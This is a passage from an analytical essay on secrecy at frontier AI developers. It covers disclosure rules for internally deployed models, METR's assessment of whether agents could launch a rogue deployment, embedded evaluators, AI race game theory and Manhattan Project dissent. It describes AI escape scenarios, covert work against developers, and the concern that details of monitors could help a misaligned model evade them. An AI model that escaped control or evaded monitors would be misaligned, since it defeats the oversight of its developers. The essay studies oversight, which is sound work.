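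AIREA would give the government the deepest access, including to model weights. But officials would have to know which company to ask, and they would have no obvious reason to ask one that never releases its system. New York would learn from RAISE's register which companies to watch, but not which models they run internally. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where inspectors work on site, and with drug trials, where regulators see the protocol before the trial starts.

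The fixes Kwon and Casper consider all have drawbacks. A law could cover any system that does work the company relies on, whatever the company calls it, but regulators would struggle to verify which systems those are. A limit on total computing power used would be easier to check but might be a poor measure of danger. Regulators could require logs of every modification, if they could hire people able to read them. Penalties could include fines scaled to revenue, or a ban on outside releases until the company complies. These depend on someone discovering the violation, and Kwon and Casper expect that person will often be an employee.

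### What developers could disclose

The laws require summaries but specify little of their content, so Charnock and colleagues listed what the summaries should include. They define internal deployment more broadly than Apollo does, counting any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as research or producing training data, even if customers can use it too. This seems sensible, because a model with write access to the company's code is a concern whether or not it is also on sale.

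The list has 15 items in four groups:

- Capabilities: how the internal models relate to public ones; their scores on tests of AI research and engineering; the share of the company's internal model use that goes to them; and where their abilities differ from those of public models, for instance in hacking.
- Usage: which tasks they do; how long they work without human steering, from seconds to days; and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how.
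- Safety measures: what is in place; how the company has tried to break it; and how the models score in tests for misalignment and for how well people can monitor them.
- Governance: which uses the company forbids; what rules and reporting channels staff have; which behaviours it watches for and how it would respond; how often it reviews its practices; and roughly how many people have access, and how senior they are.

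If that is too much, they would start with four items: the behaviours a company watches for and its planned responses, the gap in ability between internal and public models, the safety measures, and the share of pipeline changes that experts review. The last may be the most useful, because it is a number and relates directly to Apollo's fear that people will stop checking the work.

Charnock and colleagues want companies to report on their internal use of AI systems whenever it changes significantly, or every 90 days, whichever is sooner. Reports tied only to model releases would leave out internal work that never leads to a product. Companies would publish a general version and give the details to regulators or trusted evaluators.

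A company could still understate its risks. Charnock and colleagues think the incentive to mislead is weak, because a written record would embarrass the company if its claims later proved false. They accept that outside checks are also needed. Their view of the incentive seems optimistic, since a false claim would be exposed only if someone eventually saw the facts.

### What four companies showed METR

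The broadest outside check so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026, and METR published it on 19 May.

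METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust, so a company that tried to find it and shut it down should have been able to. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

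This is considerably better evidence than outsiders had when Apollo wrote, and it gives some support to the loss-of-control scenario, though it doesn't show that the scenario has happened. It also goes out of date quickly, and the assessment was already four months old when OpenAI described its restricted model in July. METR tentatively plans another round for late 2026.

The terms limited how much the public could learn. Companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR calls an improvement on past arrangements. But any company could withdraw silently before approving the release of its information, and each could redact or anonymise facts about itself. METR flagged only the redactions it thought highly relevant to its conclusions. It says it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central, partly to preserve its relationships with the companies.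 METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies have given it access and free use of their models.

Even so, METR concluded in its review of Anthropic's February risk report that the section on automated research didn't adequately support its own conclusion. One objection was that Anthropic had missed the possibility that research would speed up substantially.

### Embedded evaluators

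Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let independent groups test early versions of its models before release. Such tests usually begin when a company is preparing a product, which can be long after its staff have started using the model.

In September 2026, Amodei pledged to bring outside evaluators into Anthropic and give them access like an employee's, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. By late November, Anthropic had largely done this with one group, while OpenAI had signed up four groups on much narrower terms.

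Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, a business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for this work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they examine. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's own four requirements include independence, with no financial or operational ties. Faculty doesn't seem to meet that requirement.

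The six METR staff now at Anthropic are a stronger case. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that their access is roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see the model architecture, customer data or legally privileged material. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

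OpenAI signed its agreements on 16 November. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have six people at the company for four months, testing whether models might covertly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower job than it had proposed. Transluce has six weeks to judge how good OpenAI's alignment tests are, and can't publish results about models that exist only inside the company. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

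Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that "nobody has access to internal Slack." She adds that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees. Apollo's assessors must bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone who contacts them and isn't on the approved list. They can't publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, but they can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Mowshowitz's main complaint is that these arrangements fall well short of the employee-level access Altman promised. He adds that none of the four groups is checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

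OpenAI replies that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. It has also agreed not to withhold information just because it is unfavourable. These are useful studies by credible groups, but an employee who couldn't read Slack or talk freely to colleagues wouldn't learn much about the company, so Mowshowitz seems right about the pledge. UA.News reports that Apollo hadn't given a start date.

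### Would disclosure help rivals and thieves?

The obvious objection to disclosing this information is that it gives secrets away. A description of how staff use a model could reveal a new research method, and a detailed account of a monitoring system could help an intruder or a misaligned model evade it.

Charnock and colleagues reply that what a company can disclose, and to whom, depends on the information. A company can tell a regulator about a new model family first and the public a little later. It can publish the share of its computing power that goes to internal models without revealing its total computing power. Describing how it trains a model to behave well generally reveals no specific weakness, whereas describing the filters and monitors meant to catch bad behaviour might. They propose sending those details to regulators or evaluators through the secure channels that auditors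 already use. Kwon and Casper note that banking, nuclear power and medicine already have similar arrangements.

But developers also worried that embedded evaluators would carry secrets to competitors, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The remedies under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from serving two companies at once. Anthropic has walled off its METR team even from METR colleagues who work with the company on other projects.

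These precautions don't help much when the secret information is the evidence an evaluator needs. Someone judging how well a company can monitor its model may need to know about the architecture, which is what Anthropic most wants to keep from rivals. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The company still decides what to share, though METR's right to complain publicly about redactions should discourage it from abusing that power.

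Confidential reporting also does little to spare a company embarrassment, because the regulator may still dislike what it reads. A company that expects to disclose its failures might look less hard for them. Charnock and colleagues think finding problems early is worth the discomfort, which is probably true for the public but only sometimes for the company.

Charnock and colleagues are more cautious about publishing figures on computing power. If one developer announced that it had moved a large share of its chips to automated research, its rivals might feel they had to do the same. If even a rough summary would have that effect, they would keep the numbers out of public reports and give them only to regulators or to evaluators under a non-disclosure agreement.

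## Does secrecy make a race between developers more dangerous?

Charnock and colleagues worry that publishing figures on computing power would push rivals to match them. This concern fits an older argument in game theory that, if developers are racing, it might be safer for them not to know how close the race is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) made this argument with a simple model, and later models both support and qualify it.

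### A race between two teams

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

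A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team that thinks "better us than them" has a high *e*. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the trailing team can overtake only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth almost *s* − Δ to the trailing team, because that is the chance its AI works. If it holds back, the leader wins and the trailing team gets (1 − *e*)*s*. So it overtakes only if

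*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader chooses the highest level of safety that doesn't make it worthwhile for the other team to overtake, which is *s* = min(1, Δ/*e*).

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. To draw level, the trailing team would have to cut its own safety to 0.2. Winning would then be worth 0.2 to it, the same as letting the leader win (0.5 × 0.4). If the leader had chosen complete safety, the trailing team could have won with safety just under 0.8, which it would much prefer to the 0.5 it gets from losing. At this level of enmity, the leader needs a lead of at least 0.5 to choose complete safety without being overtaken.

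### The curse of too much information

If each team knows only its own capability, a strong team takes more care because it expects to win, while a weak team takes more risks to improve its chances. With two teams, the equilibrium is *s* = *c*/(1 + *e*), capped at 1. The stronger team still wins, so the risk of disaster is high only if both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, the risk is high whenever the top two teams are close in capability. As μ grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls in proportion to 1/μ², faster than the chance that they are close, which falls in proportion to 1/μ.

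In the third case, teams don't even know their own capability, so both choose the same safety level and each has a 50% chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when *s* = μ/(2*e*), again up to a maximum of 1.

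Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams, averaged over their possible capabilities:

| Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (μ) | Teams know nothing | Each knows only its own capability | Each knows both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
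| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

The paper's most surprising result is that a race is always safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A company can't achieve this through secrecy, because it still knows its own progress. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI teams in 2013 were ignorant of their own capability, since nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would succeed. This seems much less true of a developer that measures every model it trains.

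The last two columns matter most for closed teams, and they show that secrecy doesn't consistently reduce the danger. In the first row, where enmity is moderate and corner-cutting can make up for a lot of missing skill, secrecy makes disaster more likely. Secrecy reduces the risk most, proportionally, when skill matters far more than corner-cutting, but the risk is already lower in those cases.

### When the better team can lose

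In this model the highest score always wins, but real research involves luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for that luck. Two states race for a dangerous military technology, and a state whose score is higher by *k* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*mk*)), where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 77% when it is 6 and 98% when it is 20.

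Learning a rival's capability can then lead states to compete less if they are far apart, or to cut corners if they are close. In a very decisive race, the corner-cutting can outweigh the reduced competition, and Armstrong and colleagues' warning holds if enmity is high. In a less decisive race, cutting corners gains a state little even when the two are level, so openness is safer. In one example, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, the switch between these outcomes comes at *m* = 6.

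Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a race's decisiveness is low when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one. Large AI models trained on more data and chips look like iterations. But a new method such as the one behind o1 can still change which developer leads, so it's hard to say how decisive the AI race is.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also give historical examples. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of them as early as 1959. The United States built quickly in response. When it learned in 1961 that its estimates were wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. This is only partly an example of secrecy feeding an exaggerated fear of a rival, because the United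 States built most of the more than 1,000 missiles it had by 1965 after it knew the truth.

Other cases suggest that secrecy can avoid provoking rivals. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in public view, and the United States, which had not been rushing, launched its own within four months. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme, assembled its first weapon in 1979, and did not set off a race with its rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so they are a weak test of it.

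OpenAI's reported mistake about how much its rivals knew of o1's method may be a small version of the missile scare. In the two-team model, a leader who is ahead by 0.2 but believes the lead is only 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.2, when it could have chosen 0.4 and still kept its lead. This raises the chance of disaster from 60% to 80%. The formal models mostly leave out this kind of mistake, because in them everyone at least knows the true range of capabilities.

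### Sharing progress and sharing methods

In these models, openness means that rivals learn how far a team has got, but it doesn't help them catch up. A company that publishes its code or training method also shrinks its own lead, which is Bostrom's main concern in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017).

If everyone has the same algorithms, he argues, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data, and more of them end up near the front. If making an AI safe takes six months of extra work once the system is otherwise finished, a developer with a year's lead can do that work and still be first. In a tight race, a developer that did the work would lose the lead to someone less careful. The same goes for a safety method that makes the system run a hundred times slower. With enough competitors, at least one will probably go ahead without adequate safeguards.

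More competitors also increase the danger in the original model. With public capabilities, μ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 67%. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument, which is that an industry shifts resources from safety to speed when it splits into more firms.

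However, a bigger lead isn't always safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, presents a model in which the risk between bitter rivals can fall as the trailing side catches up. Presumably, a state that is far behind and dreads losing may see a gamble on unsafe technology as its only chance.

Bostrom thinks openness about safety techniques and about a developer's goals is plausibly good, because outsiders can then contribute to the safety work and supervise the plans. He also accepts that sharing code makes a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI. He is less sure about openness on capabilities, which he lists as only "possibly" tightening the race.

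### Secrecy and agreements to slow down

Armstrong and colleagues admit in a footnote that secrecy can hinder trust and so make agreements harder to reach. Their model can't capture this effect because each team chooses its level of safety only once, whereas real developers watch each other for years and can change course.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate *g*, on a scale where 1 is the fastest a firm can develop AI. Once the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. They can agree to keep pace with safety research, each threatening to race if it catches the other racing.

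If firms can hide their models for a time *L* before deploying them, a firm that cheats can race undetected for that long and build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*), where *g* is the speed of a firm doing safety research as a fraction of top speed. If *g* is one half (an invented figure), six months of hidden racing, as long as OpenAI kept GPT-4 internal, would give a firm a lead worth three months of full-speed work. If the risk is very low, the firms race however long *L* is. In the middle range of risk, they keep cooperating only if *L* is short enough. If the risk is high enough, each has reason to hold back even if it can't see what the other is doing.

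Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the lag by tracking a company's internal progress. This would work only if someone told the rival what the evaluators found, or at least whether the company was keeping its word. Even then, the firms could still race if each expects the other to.

Better detection can also backfire. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows this with a model in which a firm that stops can't start again. If firms are too slow to learn that a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes. Faster detection usually helps, but firms that only partly trust each other may then wait for proof that the other has stopped first. This can destroy an arrangement in which both would have stopped at once, until detection becomes fast enough to restore it.

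Monitoring a rival also costs money, and each side has to pay for more of it when the other can hide more. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a pause between the United States and China, such as the five-year one proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its calculations, halving the cost of monitoring keeps the deal worthwhile until about month 32, and doubling it rules out a deal from the start.

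*The IAEA Solution*, a model by Stafford and Trager, describes a pact in which the trailing side gives up one dangerous line of research and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the prize for being first is large, the pact works only for gaps of certain sizes, so both sides would need a fair idea of how far apart they are.

Secrecy can also hide corner-cutting. In the model of *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams share the market in proportion to their speed, but a careless team that gets found out earns nothing. Suppose a careless team works 1.5 times as fast as a careful rival, so that it takes 60% of the market instead of 50%. Ignoring the cost of precautions, it earns more on average only if its chance of being found out is below one in six. A closed team can probably keep that chance low. Racing in turn gives developers more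 reason to be secretive, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that this secrecy makes public debate about the risks harder.

### Which assumptions decide the answer

Nobody has measured enmity, decisiveness or μ for AI companies, so the models can't give a real probability of disaster. They do show that the case for secrecy depends on the kind of contest developers are in. Someone who expects a single, decisive contest between hostile and nearly equal rivals has a reason to want capabilities kept secret, while someone who expects a long one, in which developers can respond to each other and make deals, has a reason to want them known. Companies' behavior so far seems closer to the long contest, though that could change if one of them thought it was a few months from automating its own research.

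Most of these models also assume that a disaster hurts every competitor. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and colleagues give all firms a payoff of zero if there is a disaster. A company that expects other people to bear most of the harm has much less reason to hold back, even if it knows exactly where its rivals stand.

A trusted inspector could confirm a developer's capabilities and precautions without revealing its methods. This would preserve the lead that Bostrom wants careful developers to have and make it harder to cheat on an agreement. But it would still reveal when a race is close, so it is a bad idea if the race is decisive and nobody is willing to make a deal.

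## How do governments run secret research, and what happened when scientists inside objected?

A government can keep a project more secret than a company can, because it can imprison people who talk and hide the spending from its own legislature. Proposals for state AI projects are usually modeled on the Manhattan Project, in which the United States, with British and Canadian help, built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Several scientists on the project objected, and historians can now read much of what they wrote and see what officials did with it.

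### How Groves divided the work

General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge of the Manhattan Project, told workers only what they needed to know and forbade them to discuss their jobs with anyone except designated supervisors. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014), he was the only person who knew about the entire project, and nobody could travel between sites without his permission. Congressional leaders agreed to secret budgets with no legislative oversight, which excluded most of the people with authority over the project who might have questioned it.

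Badge colours showed how much a person was allowed to know. At Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, senior scientists had white badges, which let them attend lectures on the project's progress. Construction workers and junior engineers generally had red or blue badges, and many people on the project did not know they were helping to make a bomb.

The scientists resented these rules, and at Los Alamos they won an exception. The laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, wanted free discussion within the laboratory and accepted tight controls on leaks in return. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, Groves complained about the weekly colloquium, Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale, and they agreed to admit scientists but not technicians. Groves still banned discussion of production schedules and of engineering details at the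 project's other sites, even though Los Alamos needed both.

Officials also read private mail and monitored some telephone calls, and night patrols confiscated about thirty unsecured documents a week. None of this stopped Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, two Los Alamos scientists who each passed weapon designs to the Soviet Union without knowing about the other. Much of what they gave away was presumably information they needed for their work. Access lists at AI companies also can't stop people from leaking information they are allowed to see.

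### Rotblat's departure

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British mission at Los Alamos, had joined because he feared that Germany would get the bomb first. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. Late that year, Rotblat learned that Germany had abandoned its project, and he asked to go home.

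The head of intelligence at Los Alamos responded by accusing Rotblat, in a thick dossier, of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat could easily show that the dated conversations in it were invented. The intelligence chief conceded that the dossier was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. They agreed on the cover story that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve, after a box containing his research notes and letters had disappeared on the way to New York.

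Rotblat published his reasons four decades later in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), where he warns that he has left out personal matters and that they weren't unimportant. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports a biographer's argument that Rotblat was partly pushed out. Groves was quarrelling with the British over French scientists who wanted to return to Paris, and James Chadwick, who led the British mission, could simplify matters by sending home its non-British members. Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship. OSTI's *Joseph Rotblat* describes him as the only wartime scientist to leave Los Alamos on moral grounds, but he could have had a moral reason to leave and also a boss who was glad to see him go.

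The ban on giving his reasons probably affected his colleagues more than him. Nobody at Los Alamos could learn from his departure that a fellow scientist thought the original reason for building the bomb was gone. Groves may also have restricted the news about Germany. In a comment on Wellerstein's post, the historian Stan Norris writes that Groves tried to limit its spread so that the scientists would keep working.

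Rotblat didn't think secrecy was the main reason others stayed. The reason he heard most often was scientific curiosity, as people wanted to see whether their calculations were right. Some believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let someone else decide how to use it.

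### The Franck Report

On 1 June 1945, the government's Interim Committee concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. The physicist Arthur Compton told scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which was part of the bomb project. Seven of them, chaired by James Franck, finished a reply on 11 June.

In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other nations in a desert or on a barren island. They argued that this made sense whether or not countries could later agree to control nuclear weapons. If an agreement was possible, a surprise attack would destroy the trust it needed. If it wasn't, an arms race would begin as soon as the United States revealed the bomb, so the United States should delay revealing it and let rivals work "on the basis of guesswork".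 In this second argument they treated secrecy as useful, much as some of the race models do. But they didn't expect secrecy to work for long, because scientists elsewhere already knew the basic physics. They guessed that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Franck took the report to Washington himself. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide falsely told him that Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, was out of town, so he gave it to one of Stimson's assistants. Compton attached a note criticising the report for ignoring the lives the bomb would probably save. He added that unless the bomb was used in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what the next war would be like. On 16 June, a panel of four scientists, including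 Compton and Oppenheimer, saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

Some senior colleagues considered the proposal and rejected it, but the Chicago scientists had no way to hear their reasons and answer them. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted most of the report, later remembered feeling surrounded by a "soundproof wall". It's uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the report.

After the war, Rabinowitch asked permission to publish the report, and the censors allowed a cut version in 1946. *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) compares that version with the original. Some cuts had a plausible technical purpose, such as removing references to thorium, whose importance to the United States was probably still secret. Other changes were purely political. The censors deleted a warning that a surprise attack could ruin the chances of an international agreement,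 and they softened a line about not leaving the decision to "military tacticians alone". They obliterated one sentence so thoroughly that Wellerstein could decipher it only in 2014, from an original copy. It seems to have expressed the fear that other nations would come to see the United States as "a nascent Germany".

### Szilard's petition

Leo Szilard, the Chicago laboratory's chief physicist and a member of Franck's committee, had helped to start the American bomb effort in 1939. In the spring of 1945, he took a memorandum against using the bomb to James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, who refused to pass it on to President Truman. Szilard then wrote a petition, and in a covering letter to colleagues at other sites he urged them to take a moral stand, noting that Germans who had failed to protest against the Nazis were widely condemned (Szilard, 1945, *Szilard petition, cover letter,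 July 4, 1945*).

Szilard toned down the petition over several drafts. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), was dated 17 July, a day after the first nuclear test. The signatories asked Truman to rule out using the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Even then, they wanted him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding.

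Seventy people at the Chicago laboratory signed the petition, including Szilard. They ranged from an assistant director to junior chemists, a technician and a "computer" (a person employed to do calculations). Another 67 signed at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium, before the military stopped the petition there on the grounds that it implied the project had a usable weapon. At Los Alamos, where most people would have understood what the petition was about, Oppenheimer persuaded the physicist Edward Teller not to circulate it.

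Compartmentalisation also limited how many people could sign. Few people at any one site knew enough about their own work even to consider signing, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence of what the project's workers would have thought had they known about the bomb.

Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Groves through Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols. Groves kept it until August before sending it to Stimson's office, where an assistant filed it as "Secret". Neither Stimson nor Truman saw it before the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August. The official route let Groves, whose own project was at issue, control when, and in effect whether, the president would read the petition.

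The petition might not have changed the decision. The Interim Committee had already given its advice, and Lilli Hornig, a chemist at Los Alamos who liked the idea of the petition, thought the military had made up its mind long before. Truman could also have argued that the surrender terms he and his allies published at Potsdam on 26 July met the petition's main request, though they did not mention the atomic bomb.

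Groves was looking for evidence against Szilard while the petition was still circulating. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* describes his letter to Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, who had once employed Szilard. Groves hoped to learn whether Szilard had given away classified information, but the effort failed. Szilard's fame gave him some protection that a research assistant didn't have. The National Archives hold two lists that sort the signatories into "Important" and "Not Important" and give the dates when many of them left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the petition online, reasonably infers that officials probably used the lists for retaliation. Few of the signatories continued in weapons work after the war. Many couldn't get a clearance, and others had moral objections.

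The Chicago scientists had more opportunity to influence policy after Hiroshima because they could speak publicly. Rabinowitch and others founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945 and campaigned for civilian control of atomic energy, which Congress established the following year.

### Clearances and knowledge that is secret from birth

The United States still applies Groves's rule to classified information. Even someone with a top secret clearance needs a work-related reason to see each secret.

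Most information becomes classified because an authorised official decides that its release could damage national security. A 2009 executive order lets officials classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produces for it.

The rule for nuclear weapons information is stricter. FAS's *Security Classification of Information* explains that Congress continued the Manhattan Project's rigid controls in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a legal category called Restricted Data. It covers all data on the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, and on producing the plutonium or enriched uranium for them, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is restricted even if nobody has marked the document. On the usual reading, a physicist who works out a new bomb design at home from library books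 may not share it.

The rule was famously tested in 1979, when the government obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article that drew largely on unclassified sources to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar material, so the courts never decided whether the rule violates the right to free speech.

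No such rule exists for AI. If an OpenAI researcher discovers a better training method, it's a trade secret, and the company may publish it, sell it or give it away. Congress could extend the "born secret" idea to the most powerful models, but the boundary would be very hard to draw. Almost nobody needs a hydrogen bomb design for civilian purposes, whereas the same few lines of code might improve both a dangerous model and a translation app. The rule would also change what an objector risks. An employee who reveals a trade secret may lose a job, shares and a lawsuit, and in serious cases face prosecution. With Restricted Data, prison is a standing possibility. (Separate and generally narrower whistleblower laws apply to classified work.)

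Officials can also remove people by withdrawing their clearances, without having to prove they did anything wrong. In November 1946, as he handed the project over to civilians, Groves wrote to the new chairman, David Lilienthal, that he had cleared some people despite considerable doubt about their loyalty, generally because the project needed their skills. He now saw no reason to keep them. Wellerstein thinks Szilard was probably one of them, and reads the letter largely as Groves's attempt to protect himself from blame.

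### Calls for a Manhattan Project for AI

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AI at least as capable as people at all mental tasks). It wanted the government to offer long-term contracts to AI, cloud computing and data centre companies, so private firms would have done much of the building. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission presented almost no evidence that China was racing to build it.

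In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, with a few hundred core researchers working in a secure facility. He presented this as a forecast, not a recommendation, and gave two reasons: no startup could keep its weights from Chinese intelligence, and a technology with such military importance needed a proper chain of command. The many break-ins of 2026 give the first reason some support. The strength of the second depends on how much one trusts that chain of command, and the way officials in an earlier one handled Szilard's petition gives some reason for doubt.

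Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang replied in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that an American crash programme would provoke the danger it was meant to prevent. A state that got far ahead in AI might be able to disarm its rivals, they argue, so its rivals wouldn't wait for it to succeed. Those rivals could see the project coming, because huge data centres and their power supplies are hard to hide from satellites and spies. They would then sabotage it, beginning with cyberattacks and perhaps going as far as bombing the data centres. The three expect the threat of sabotage to deter every side from trying, a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

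That argument assumes that rivals can tell roughly how close a project is to success. They can count cooling towers in satellite images, but they can't detect a new training method that way. A rival that misjudged a project's progress might attack a harmless project or ignore a dangerous one.

### What the US government has done so far

The closest thing to an official Manhattan Project for AI is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. The order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. It directs the Department of Energy, which inherited the wartime laboratories, to combine their supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI-assisted research. The aim is to speed up research in fields such as fusion and new materials. Much of the planning has been public, and the order doesn't set up a secret team to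 build superintelligence.

The US government has gained access to AI mostly by working with the companies that develop it. In June 2025, the US Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time reserve lieutenant colonels to advise it: Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Shyam Sankar of the data company Palantir, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, who previously led research at OpenAI. The same month, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security agencies that refuse less often to work with classified material. OpenAI has put one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos for use by nuclear weapons scientists and others.

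These arrangements divide knowledge much as Groves did. Company staff know how the model works, and agency staff know what they use it for. A company's safety team could spend months testing a model and still lack the clearance to find out what it does on a classified network.

In October 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", using his preferred name for AI. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* lists its leaders as Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and three other officials, and says it answers directly to the president and his chief of staff. Its job is to coordinate policy and keep the United States ahead. It won't operate as a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*.

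The force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. That gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers and didn't discuss new laws or rules. Its leaders also warned companies not to delay reporting incidents. One of them, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, is to build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches and hacks. This could help officials see more of what happens inside closed teams, but the public won't necessarily see what companies report, and the announced plans don't include a way for individual employees to report.

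### China and Britain

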